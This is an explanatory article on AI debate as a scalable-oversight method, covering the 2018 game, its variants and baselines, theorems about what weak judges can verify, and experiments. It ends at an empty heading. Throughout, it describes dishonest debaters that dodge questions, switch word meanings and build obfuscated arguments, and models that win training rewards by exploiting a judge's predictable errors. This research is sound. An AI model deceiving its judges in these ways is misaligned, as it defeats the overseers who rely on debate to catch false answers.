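# When AI debate is a suitable way to verify AI answers

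## How AI debate works and what it is asked to verify

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them is right. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. It is one of a family of methods called scalable oversight, which aim to let a weaker supervisor accurately supervise a more capable AI. The name is also used for a different technique, in which several copies of a model discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two because the majority-vote version has no judge to convince.

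Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. Where no answer key exists, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they rate highly. Raters need not be able to produce a good answer themselves. Someone who could never program a simulated robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot usefully rate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) considers an autonomous agent that receives a loosely worded request for an analysis, and concludes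 that even an expert would find its full output very difficult to judge directly.

A second AI could look for a flaw in the first AI's answer and point it out. But the supervisor would then have to decide whether the flaw is real, which may be just as hard, and the first AI may have a good reply. In a debate, the two AIs continue the exchange until they reach a claim the supervisor can judge.

### The game and its premise

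In the 2018 game, both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent gains exactly what the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

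Debate depends on what "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a false answer is easy for the opponent to beat, and an agent's best strategy for winning is to answer correctly. The hope is that at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper supports this with a theorem about perfect play before an idealised judge, but treats the premise itself as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

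"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for the best destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, including ones about beaches and average temperatures, but the debate follows only one branch. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that branch because two strong opponents chose it, each looking for the point that would most damage the other's case.

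For example, suppose eight expenses of 40, 15, 30, 25, 60, 10, 35 and 20 add up to 235, but one debater, the proposer, claims the total is 245. The other debater, the critic, disputes it. The proposer must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks only that the two subtotals add up to 245, without adding all eight expenses. Since the correct subtotals are 110 and 125, at least one of the proposer's must be false. The proposer gives 110 and 135. The critic, which has done the sum, points to the second half. The proposer splits the 135 into 70 and 65, and the critic points to the 65. The proposer must now name the two expenses that make 65, and it says 45 and 20. The critic points to the 45. The judge looks at the seventh expense and finds that it is 35, so the proposer loses.

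The proposer could have put the extra 10 on a different line, but some line had to contain it. If the proposer had given the true total at the start, every subtotal down to the last line would have been correct, and the critic would have had no error to point to. The judge saves little work when there are eight lines, but a dispute over a million lines takes only twenty halvings, and the judge still does one small addition per round and looks up one entry in total. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, and the judge only has to test a single number at the end.

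The sum is an easy case for debate because a false total must have a false part, the critic can tell which part it is, and the judge can read the last line without help. Irving and colleagues say that narrowing down in this way works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. For example, a claim that a research plan is promising may rest on a dozen weak considerations, with no single line for the judge to look up.

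### Variants

In the 2018 game, the agents choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie. Most experiments assign the sides instead. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and many later experimenters did the same. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement. It also allows a clean test of the premise that honesty is the better strategy, which must be true if the honest side keeps winning. But the setup is somewhat artificial, because developers have already trained today's models to be truthful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had to require each debater to keep to one consistent general position, in case the two ended up saying the same thing in different words.

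In "open debate", an intermediate arrangement used in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues don't require opposition. Their proposer writes its own solution and their critic decides whether to agree, which makes the critic more of a checker than an advocate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also uses a proposer and a critic, but gives the critic a quite different incentive by making their rewards opposed. If the proposer receives *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*, so the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one.

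The order of speaking also varies. Debaters may alternate, so that each can answer what the other has just said but one gets the last word, or they may speak simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds. Simultaneous turns treat the two sides alike, although Irving and colleagues expected them to make the game noisier or harder to learn. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating turns. Carro and colleagues kept every round simultaneous because earlier work had found that judges tended to favour the second speaker. In the interactive version tested by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the judge may also question the debaters after each round.

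### What debate has to beat

The simplest baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers without help from the stronger AI. If debate does no better than this, the debaters have not helped the judge. Carro and colleagues measure the debaters' contribution differently, by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

Consultancy is the usual second baseline. One AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and in many versions the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a situation with this structure. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF and made the consultant defend the wrong answer exactly half the time.

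Requiring the consultant to argue for a false answer in half the cases makes debate look better by comparison. A judge who believes whatever the consultant argues would score only 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its answer, so if it is right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. A debate protocol that brought judges to 75% would beat the first baseline by 25 points but fall 5 points short of the second.

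Michael and colleagues used the coin toss to start debate and consultancy from the same even odds, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the protocol and not from how good the adviser already was. They noted that a real RLHF model may well be right more than half the time, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the 50/50 rule probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Assigned consultancy is a fair comparison for studying how an opponent changes a judge's mind, but open consultancy is a better one for deciding whether a second debater is worth adding.

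The credulous judge also shows why accuracy can mislead. Its 80% comes entirely from the adviser, and it never catches an error. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and compare two judges:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Discriminates, imperfectly | 66 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

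Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the right answers and one for the wrong answers. F1 is high only if a judge finds most members of a class and seldom puts anything else in it. Because the two scores count equally, the 20 wrong answers weigh as much as the 80 right ones. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and a judge could score well on accuracy by falling back on one verdict.

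MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely verdicts track the truth, from −1 through 0 for no relation to 1. Write TP for right answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and FN for right answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For a judge who accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the result is set to 0 by convention. In their 2026 training work, Kenton and colleagues preferred MCC partly because it falls when a judge drifts towards either accepting too much or rejecting too much. MCC also gives random guessing a score of 0 on average, however often the judge guesses "right", whereas macro-F1 varies with that rate. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses "right" at random half the time gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who does so nine times in ten gets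 about 0.40.

### A verdict or a reward

People can use the judge's decision to accept or reject a particular answer, or as a reward in training, so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers that win debates. Evidence that debate works for one use does not automatically carry over to the other. The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, after which the model can answer without a debate.

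In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues have a weaker judge model vote eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training adjusts the debaters based on these rewards, while the judge stays fixed. Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

A judge's mistakes have different effects when debate is used to check answers and when it is used to train models. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one false answer in twenty, always because it sounds authoritative. As long as the debaters stay the same, that rate stays constant, and a user can measure it and allow for it. In training, each of those false answers earns a reward, so authoritative-sounding falsehoods become more common and the error rate rises. This is reward hacking, also called judge hacking when a model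 wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Training might also fail to produce honest play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) stresses that a winning strategy for the correct answer can exist without any guarantee that the model can find it. So when a judge becomes more accurate in an experiment with fixed debaters, that is direct evidence for using debate to help a judge, but only indirect evidence for using it to train models. Michael made this point about the experiments up to 2024, which had shown that a supervisor could become more accurate, while the goal was to train models to be more accurate.

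### What the judge lacks

Debaters can have an advantage over a judge because they have seen something the judge has not (an information gap) or because they reason better about material that everyone can see (a reasoning gap). In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything one could debate, so Irving and colleagues started with an information gap. They proposed giving the debaters a source hidden from the judge, in their words replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories of several thousand words. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

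When the judge can't see the text under debate, a genuine quotation is very useful because the judge can trust it, and sometimes it settles the question. With a reasoning gap, the judge already has all the information. When Elasky and colleagues show a judge a programming problem and a proposed solution, the critic can help only by saying something the judge can check, such as an input on which the program fails. The dispute over the eight expenses was also a reasoning gap if the judge had the ledger but no time to add it up. Khan and colleagues, who worked with hidden stories, acknowledged that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than access to text.

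Whether to rely on debate depends first on the task, and on whether a false answer to it must contain a part that somebody can check. It also depends on whether the judge is a person or a weaker model, whether the judge lacks information or reasoning ability, and what the judge's known weaknesses are. Another factor is whether the decision is a verdict on one answer or a reward that will shape thousands. The harm from each kind of error matters too. Irving and colleagues thought a debate that ends in an honest "we cannot tell" does no harm, while "successful lies could be disastrous". The last factor is what other methods are available. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can mark the answers and supply the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Kenton and colleagues trained on such problems in 2026 and kept the answer key out of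 the debate only as an experiment. They note that anyone who had the key would simply use it.

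## What the theorems guarantee, and on what assumptions

In the dispute over the expenses, the judge settled a long sum by doing a few short ones. Irving and colleagues studied how far such savings can go using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Their model replaces the human judge with a fast program and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. No real debate meets these assumptions, and much of the later theoretical work tries to weaken them. But the model allows a precise statement of which questions a weak judge can settle with help from strong debaters.

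### From P to PSPACE

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Checking an exam timetable for clashes is in P. With 60 exams, a computer has 1,770 pairs to compare, and doubling the number of exams roughly quadruples the work. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. Deciding whether the exams can fit into ten days without a clash is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed timetable, though trying every possible one would take far too long. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and it contains both P and NP. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play is in PSPACE,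 since a computer could try the possible games one after another and reuse the same memory.

A judge with no help can settle questions in P. With one adviser who makes a single statement, the judge can settle questions in NP, because the adviser does the searching and the judge only checks. But if the adviser also claims that its ten-day timetable is the shortest possible, the judge can confirm that the timetable works but can't tell whether a nine-day one exists. Adding a perfect critic solves this problem, because the critic would win by producing a nine-day timetable if there were one. If the critic produces none, the judge can conclude that none exists.

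Each additional statement in a debate lets it settle harder questions. In the table below, H is the judge's program, q is the question, and x, y and so on are the debaters' statements. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The proposer wins if H outputs 1, and the critic wins if it outputs 0.

| Statements before the verdict | The proposer can win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
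| One | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the same, with more alternations | PSPACE |

The last row is the PSPACE theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers, and such a formula describes a game.

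The lower rows matter only if P and NP are different. If they are equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle settle on its own every question in the table's first four rows. Most computer scientists believe they are different, but nobody has published a proof. In late November, *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described the question as unsolved, while *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI discoveries.

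The theorem guarantees that for each problem in PSPACE, some program would judge the debate correctly. It doesn't follow that a particular judge, such as a tired person or a small language model, could settle every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. The lesson they draw is that supervision need not be what limits a model trained by debate.

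The halving method from the expenses example also works for a simulation, provided each step has a single correct outcome and the proposer states the result at each halfway point. Forty rounds then narrow a trillion steps down to one. If the simulation involves chance, a dishonest proposer can choose the "random" events so that each looks ordinary but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, like a thousand coin tosses that all land heads. The critic has no single step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues thought that real agents probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

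### Why human judgement calls for a second debater

If a polynomial-time judge can ask follow-up questions and toss coins, a single untrusted adviser can convince the judge of any true claim in PSPACE, not just those in NP. This result is the 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, and it seems to make a second debater unnecessary.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the 1992 result, IP = PSPACE, applies only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions. Steps that depend on human judgement have no formula. Theorists model such judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. When a computation includes an oracle, IP = PSPACE can fail, but the debate theorem still holds because competition between the two debaters makes up for the missing formula.

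*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) identifies cases in which one adviser is enough. One is a robust computation, whose conclusion would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers changed. The judge can then spot-check answers instead of relying on a critic. The paper's most efficient protocol needs on the order of 1/ε checks, or about a hundred if the conclusion can survive errors in 1% of the answers. A follow-up, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), is also limited to robust computations. *How to Avoid Debate* also covers oracles with a particular algebraic structure, which a database can have but human opinion presumably does not. One adviser and a few checks are not enough for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every one of a million answers being right, a judge with one adviser would have to check them all.

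In theory, a second debater is most useful when a single wrong step would overturn the conclusion. Legal contracts can have this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Random spot checks would almost certainly miss such a comma, but a critic that had read the whole contract could point to it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

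A serious weakness of the 2018 theorem is that the honest debater may need exponentially more computing power than any real system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limited the honest debater to a polynomial amount of work. In their doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less. The honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power, which formalizes the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

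In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes out the whole computation step by step, including its prediction of what a human would say wherever a step needs human judgement. The critic reads this transcript and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes *T* steps, each honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T*, but the number of human judgements is constant, so checking a ten-thousand-page contract takes no more of them than checking a ten-page one.

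Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judgements that vary from one rater to the next. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, in which the model is told to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. Suppose the proposer excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If the critic objects, raters look at that one study. The proposer wins if close to three quarters of them agree that it is flawed, and otherwise the critic wins. Truth here means agreement with the raters, so if most raters would miss a real flaw, the honest proposer has to predict that they will miss it.

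This extension also prevents rigged coin tosses. Wherever the computation needs a random number, each debater picks one between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one debater chooses at random, whatever the other picks. To keep the choices hidden, the protocol asks a separate copy of each model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, and with a language model it only requires deleting the earlier messages from the copy's context.

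When raters' judgements vary, the number of judgements the method needs grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to them. If every probability in the raters' answers shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by up to *K* points. In the worst case *K* is as large as the number of steps, and the method doesn't reduce the human work at all. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify it would collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to detect errors of about one part in 600 in the proposer's prediction. The honest side is then guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, and raising that chance would take several debates with a majority vote. The protocol was designed to prove that, when *K* is fixed, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work. A practical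 version would have to accept much less precision.

The most important condition is that the transcript must have polynomial length and a person with enough time must be able to confirm it by reading it. Debate can then reduce exhaustive human checking to a little, but it can't verify work that no human could check. The caffeine review meets this condition, but a model that picks promising drug molecules by a kind of pattern recognition and can't write down its reasons does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may do a lot of work like the drug model's. The debaters must also predict human answers very accurately. This matters in deployment because the proposal is to run the debate without a human and trust the proposer's output unless the critic objects.

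A proposer may also break a question down during the debate, without writing a full transcript. The theory is harder for this setting because of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither the judge nor the opponent can feasibly locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains the newest guarantee for it. Suppose a modelling assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject support it, and the proposer lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half of the papers support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those listed, must be falsely listed. A critic that picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the proposer instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry would reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find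 it.

The protocol handles this by letting the critic object that a breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, and the proposer loses if the objection is justified. A proposer with a true claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99 would therefore have to find another way to support it. This rule keeps the critic's work manageable. If each claim has 99 sub-claims and the debate goes three levels deep, a full search would cover 970,299 items, but a critic with a one-in-four chance at each level finds a false item about once in 64 attempts. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, on every individual question and not only on average. The paper also contains a proof that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box.

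These two guarantees suit different tasks. A mathematical proof is invalidated by one false line, but doubly-efficient debate can handle such an argument if the critic can check every line. When the critic can check only a few branches, the conclusion must hold even if the argument contains a few mistakes.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort more finely. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read, counting both the input and the transcript, so that the honest debater can always force the right verdict.

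Their main tool is the simple protocol from 2023, which they too call cross-examination, though here the word refers to one debater writing out a computation and the other pointing to an error. They apply it to circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge has to read the critic's message to learn which gate it is, then the proposer's value for that gate and for its two inputs. Naming one gate among *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, so the total is at most

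log₂(circuit size) + 3.

For a computation of 2²⁰ gates, just over a million, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and 3 to check it, 23 in total. For a computation a thousand times larger, the judge reads ten more bits.

The judge reads very little of the transcript, but the debaters still have to produce all of it. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the proposer writes more than a million values, and the critic has to go through them to find the wrong one. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a judge reads *ℓ* bits, the debaters need at most 2^*ℓ* rounds, but for 23 bits that limit is more than eight million rounds.

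The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. In any debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, the proposer can also write out that reasoning, and the critic can point to one faulty step in it. The judge then only has to check that step. *O*(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some constant times log *n* for an input of *n* bits, are therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE. The converse is nearly true. A judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at a polynomial number of places, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. Letting a computer consult one such table for each input length extends PSPACE to PSPACE/poly, which is exactly the class of questions that *O*(log *n*) bits can decide.

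No protocol can use far fewer queries. If the answer may depend on any of the *n* input bits, the judge needs at least log₂ *n* queries, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their result by saying that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but their formula gives 43 if the judge's own reasoning would fill a circuit of *n*² gates, which is still very few for an input of that size.

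In practice, answering a query can take much more work than reading one bit. A judge can check an AND gate against a four-row table, but a person might need an afternoon to check whether a study is methodologically flawed. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows how the judge works. When the judge is a language model, there are no agreed gates for the critic to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

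### When the judge sees only some of the facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, reached much less optimistic conclusions from a different model. They describe the world as a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and a question as a function of those features. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. They can't lie about a feature because the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them perfectly as features are revealed, and estimates the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

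If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, the debate gives the correct answer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. For some questions, the error averages one half over all possible worlds.

Kovařík and Carey construct several kinds of question that produce such failures. Some are unfair to one side. To show that all 20 parts of a machine are sound, the honest debater needs 20 turns, while the opponent can talk about something else. If each has only 19 turns and the judge expects most parts to be faulty, the dishonest debater wins. Other questions are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, the last unrevealed feature can always reverse the answer, so the judge may still think both answers equally likely when the debate ends. A judge who thinks ones are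 rare becomes confident after every statement but changes sides each time. Still other questions let a dishonest debater use up the honest debater's time by raising an unlikely problem that takes one turn to state and several to rebut.

The odd-or-even question shows why the two theories reach different conclusions. In Kovařík and Carey's game with 1,024 features, a judge who hears 1,023 of them from each debater still can't answer it. With cross-examination, the judge needs at most 13 bits. The proposer writes down a running tally (odd or even so far) after each feature from the second onwards, and the critic points to the entry that doesn't follow from the one before. This doesn't work in Kovařík and Carey's game because debaters there can only reveal raw facts and can't commit to a claim about many facts at once. Kovařík and Carey recognised this limitation and thought that such commitments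 were probably critical to debate's success.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues supports the theorems. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing. A search program chose the debaters' moves. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels. With the debaters choosing the pixels, it was right 74.4% of the time if the liar did not have to name a digit at the start, and 88.9% if it did. With four pixels, requiring the liar to name a digit raised accuracy from 59.7% to 85.2%.

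Kovařík and Carey also found more favourable cases. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up when measured in log odds. Each debater presents its strongest points first, and the judge's error depends only on the difference between the total weights the two sides leave out. The error is small when these totals roughly balance, but it can be large when they don't. If one side has five points of weight 1, the other has thirty points of weight 0.5, and each has time for five, the judge hears 5 against 2.5. Starting from even odds, the judge ends up 92% confident in the first side, although the full evidence favours the second by 15 to 5. The earlier claim about a promising research plan is at risk of this kind of error unless the debaters can summarise the weak points and the judge can check the summary.

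### Tests for a task

These results suggest first asking, before relying on debate, whether the task breaks down into steps that someone could check. Doubly-efficient debate applies if a reader with unlimited patience and a complete written record could confirm the answer one step at a time, as with a contract, a computer program or the caffeine review. It doesn't apply if the reader would still have to weigh the parts by intuition at the end, unless everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining them. If the critic can't redo all the work, the conclusion should also survive a few wrong sub-claims, which one can test by reversing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes.

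The judge must correctly answer whatever small question the debate ends on. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", and the judge has to decide whether it follows from the previous lines without knowing what the words mean. A person might be able to do this, but only an experiment can show whether they can. The experiment should test the judge on the questions that determined debaters actually steer towards, rather than measure average accuracy, because the debaters choose where the debate ends. If a correct computation has a million steps and the judge misjudges one step in 100,000, a dishonest critic could win at about ten of them. Choosing the test questions this way is especially important if the judge's errors are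 systematic.

Optimal play is the hardest assumption to test, because no real system plays perfectly and the theorems don't establish what happens when play is merely good. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would still be trying to be honest, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". For a particular task, one can plant known errors in otherwise good answers and count how many the critic finds, then test whether the proposer can defend correct answers against a critic that always argues for rejecting them. The two must also be about equally strong, or the stronger may make false claims that the weaker can't refute. Using the same model for both meets this requirement.

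The theorems assume debaters who already know how the judge decides, which debaters in training may not. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters have to work this out from the verdicts, one question at a time. For some problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried that two debaters who had both become honest might forget how to expose lies, and that one could then start lying again and win. So a critic that passes the planted-error test early in training should take it again later.

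Two further checks need no answer key. One is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still changing a lot at the end, the debate was too short or the question is unstable. The other, which follows from Kovařík and Carey's analysis, is to repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed. In their model, if the order greatly affects the result, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a lie can win in either order, as it does in the unfair debate about the 20 machine parts.

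## Where the guarantees fail: untraceable flaws and predictable judge errors

The theorems for debaters with limited computing power need a critic that can find a false step, and nearly all the theorems need a judge who answers the last question correctly. Either condition can fail. Researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people and found out how the first condition fails.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 testing debate with human experts in place of AI systems, as they report in *Writeup*. They took most of their later questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In the debates, one expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The team wanted judges to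 pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of the argument. The team therefore made the debates recursive, so that each one narrowed to a single claim for the judge to decide, as in the dispute over the expenses.

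Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if the word refers to the ice alone, but the spill follows only if it refers to the ice and air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked. The team responded by letting the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater, which could not tailor its definition to the attack.

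One problem remained after these changes: a dishonest debater could make a very large argument with a small flaw somewhere in it. The honest debater would know that the argument was wrong but not where, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* (2020). As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and they had no remedy.

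### Why the judge is stuck

Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, and each looks 99% likely. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A critic who says the argument probably fails is therefore right. But the critic can't name a false subclaim, and if it picks one at random, the judge will find that subclaim true 99 times out of 100.

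A sound argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. A dishonest critic can attack a sound argument by saying that a flaw probably lies somewhere among its 100 steps, without naming one. Checking some of the steps may not help the judge, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. If exactly one step is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has an even chance of finding it. A judge who sides with the proposer whenever the critic names no flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, while one who sides with the critic in those cases will reject every long honest argument.

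Obfuscated arguments are also easy to build. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and a critic who can't settle A doesn't know which. The debater then defends each assertion with a slightly more elaborate pair of claims, built on another statement that is about 50% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one final claim stays false however often the debater repeats this, so after ten levels only one claim in 1,024 is false.

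Their best-known example comes from cryptography. A dishonest debater says that a very large number has no prime factors, splits the range of possible factors into two parts, and claims that neither part contains one. Both debaters can run a quick test that proves the number has factors. But to say which part contains one, the critic would have to make progress on factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They saw no similar way to expose the physics arguments.

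An honest debater might still try to persuade the judge that the opponent's argument is of a suspicious kind. But an expert may suspect it because of a feel for physics that comes from solving hundreds of problems, which doesn't break down into steps a layperson can check. Honest arguments can be unwieldy too. The team wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about the physics questions, and each already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

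The researchers constructed these examples themselves. The examples are good evidence that obfuscated arguments exist for ordinary questions outside cryptography, but they don't show how often a debater in training would come across such arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Doubly-efficient debate aims for the first condition by making the proposer write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that can be too much work. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person could follow, so the full record has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the proposer would write out its own 1,000 steps, the critic would choose one, and the proposer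 would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. But this shortcut fails if the critic can't tell which of the first 1,000 steps is false.

The same post considers a remedy in which the proposer must show it can answer questions of this kind by solving related problems that the critic sets. The critic may know the answers because it built the problems from them. In the factoring case, it could multiply two primes it chose and ask the proposer which range contains one of them. This remedy works for only some kinds of problem.

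### Prover-estimator debate

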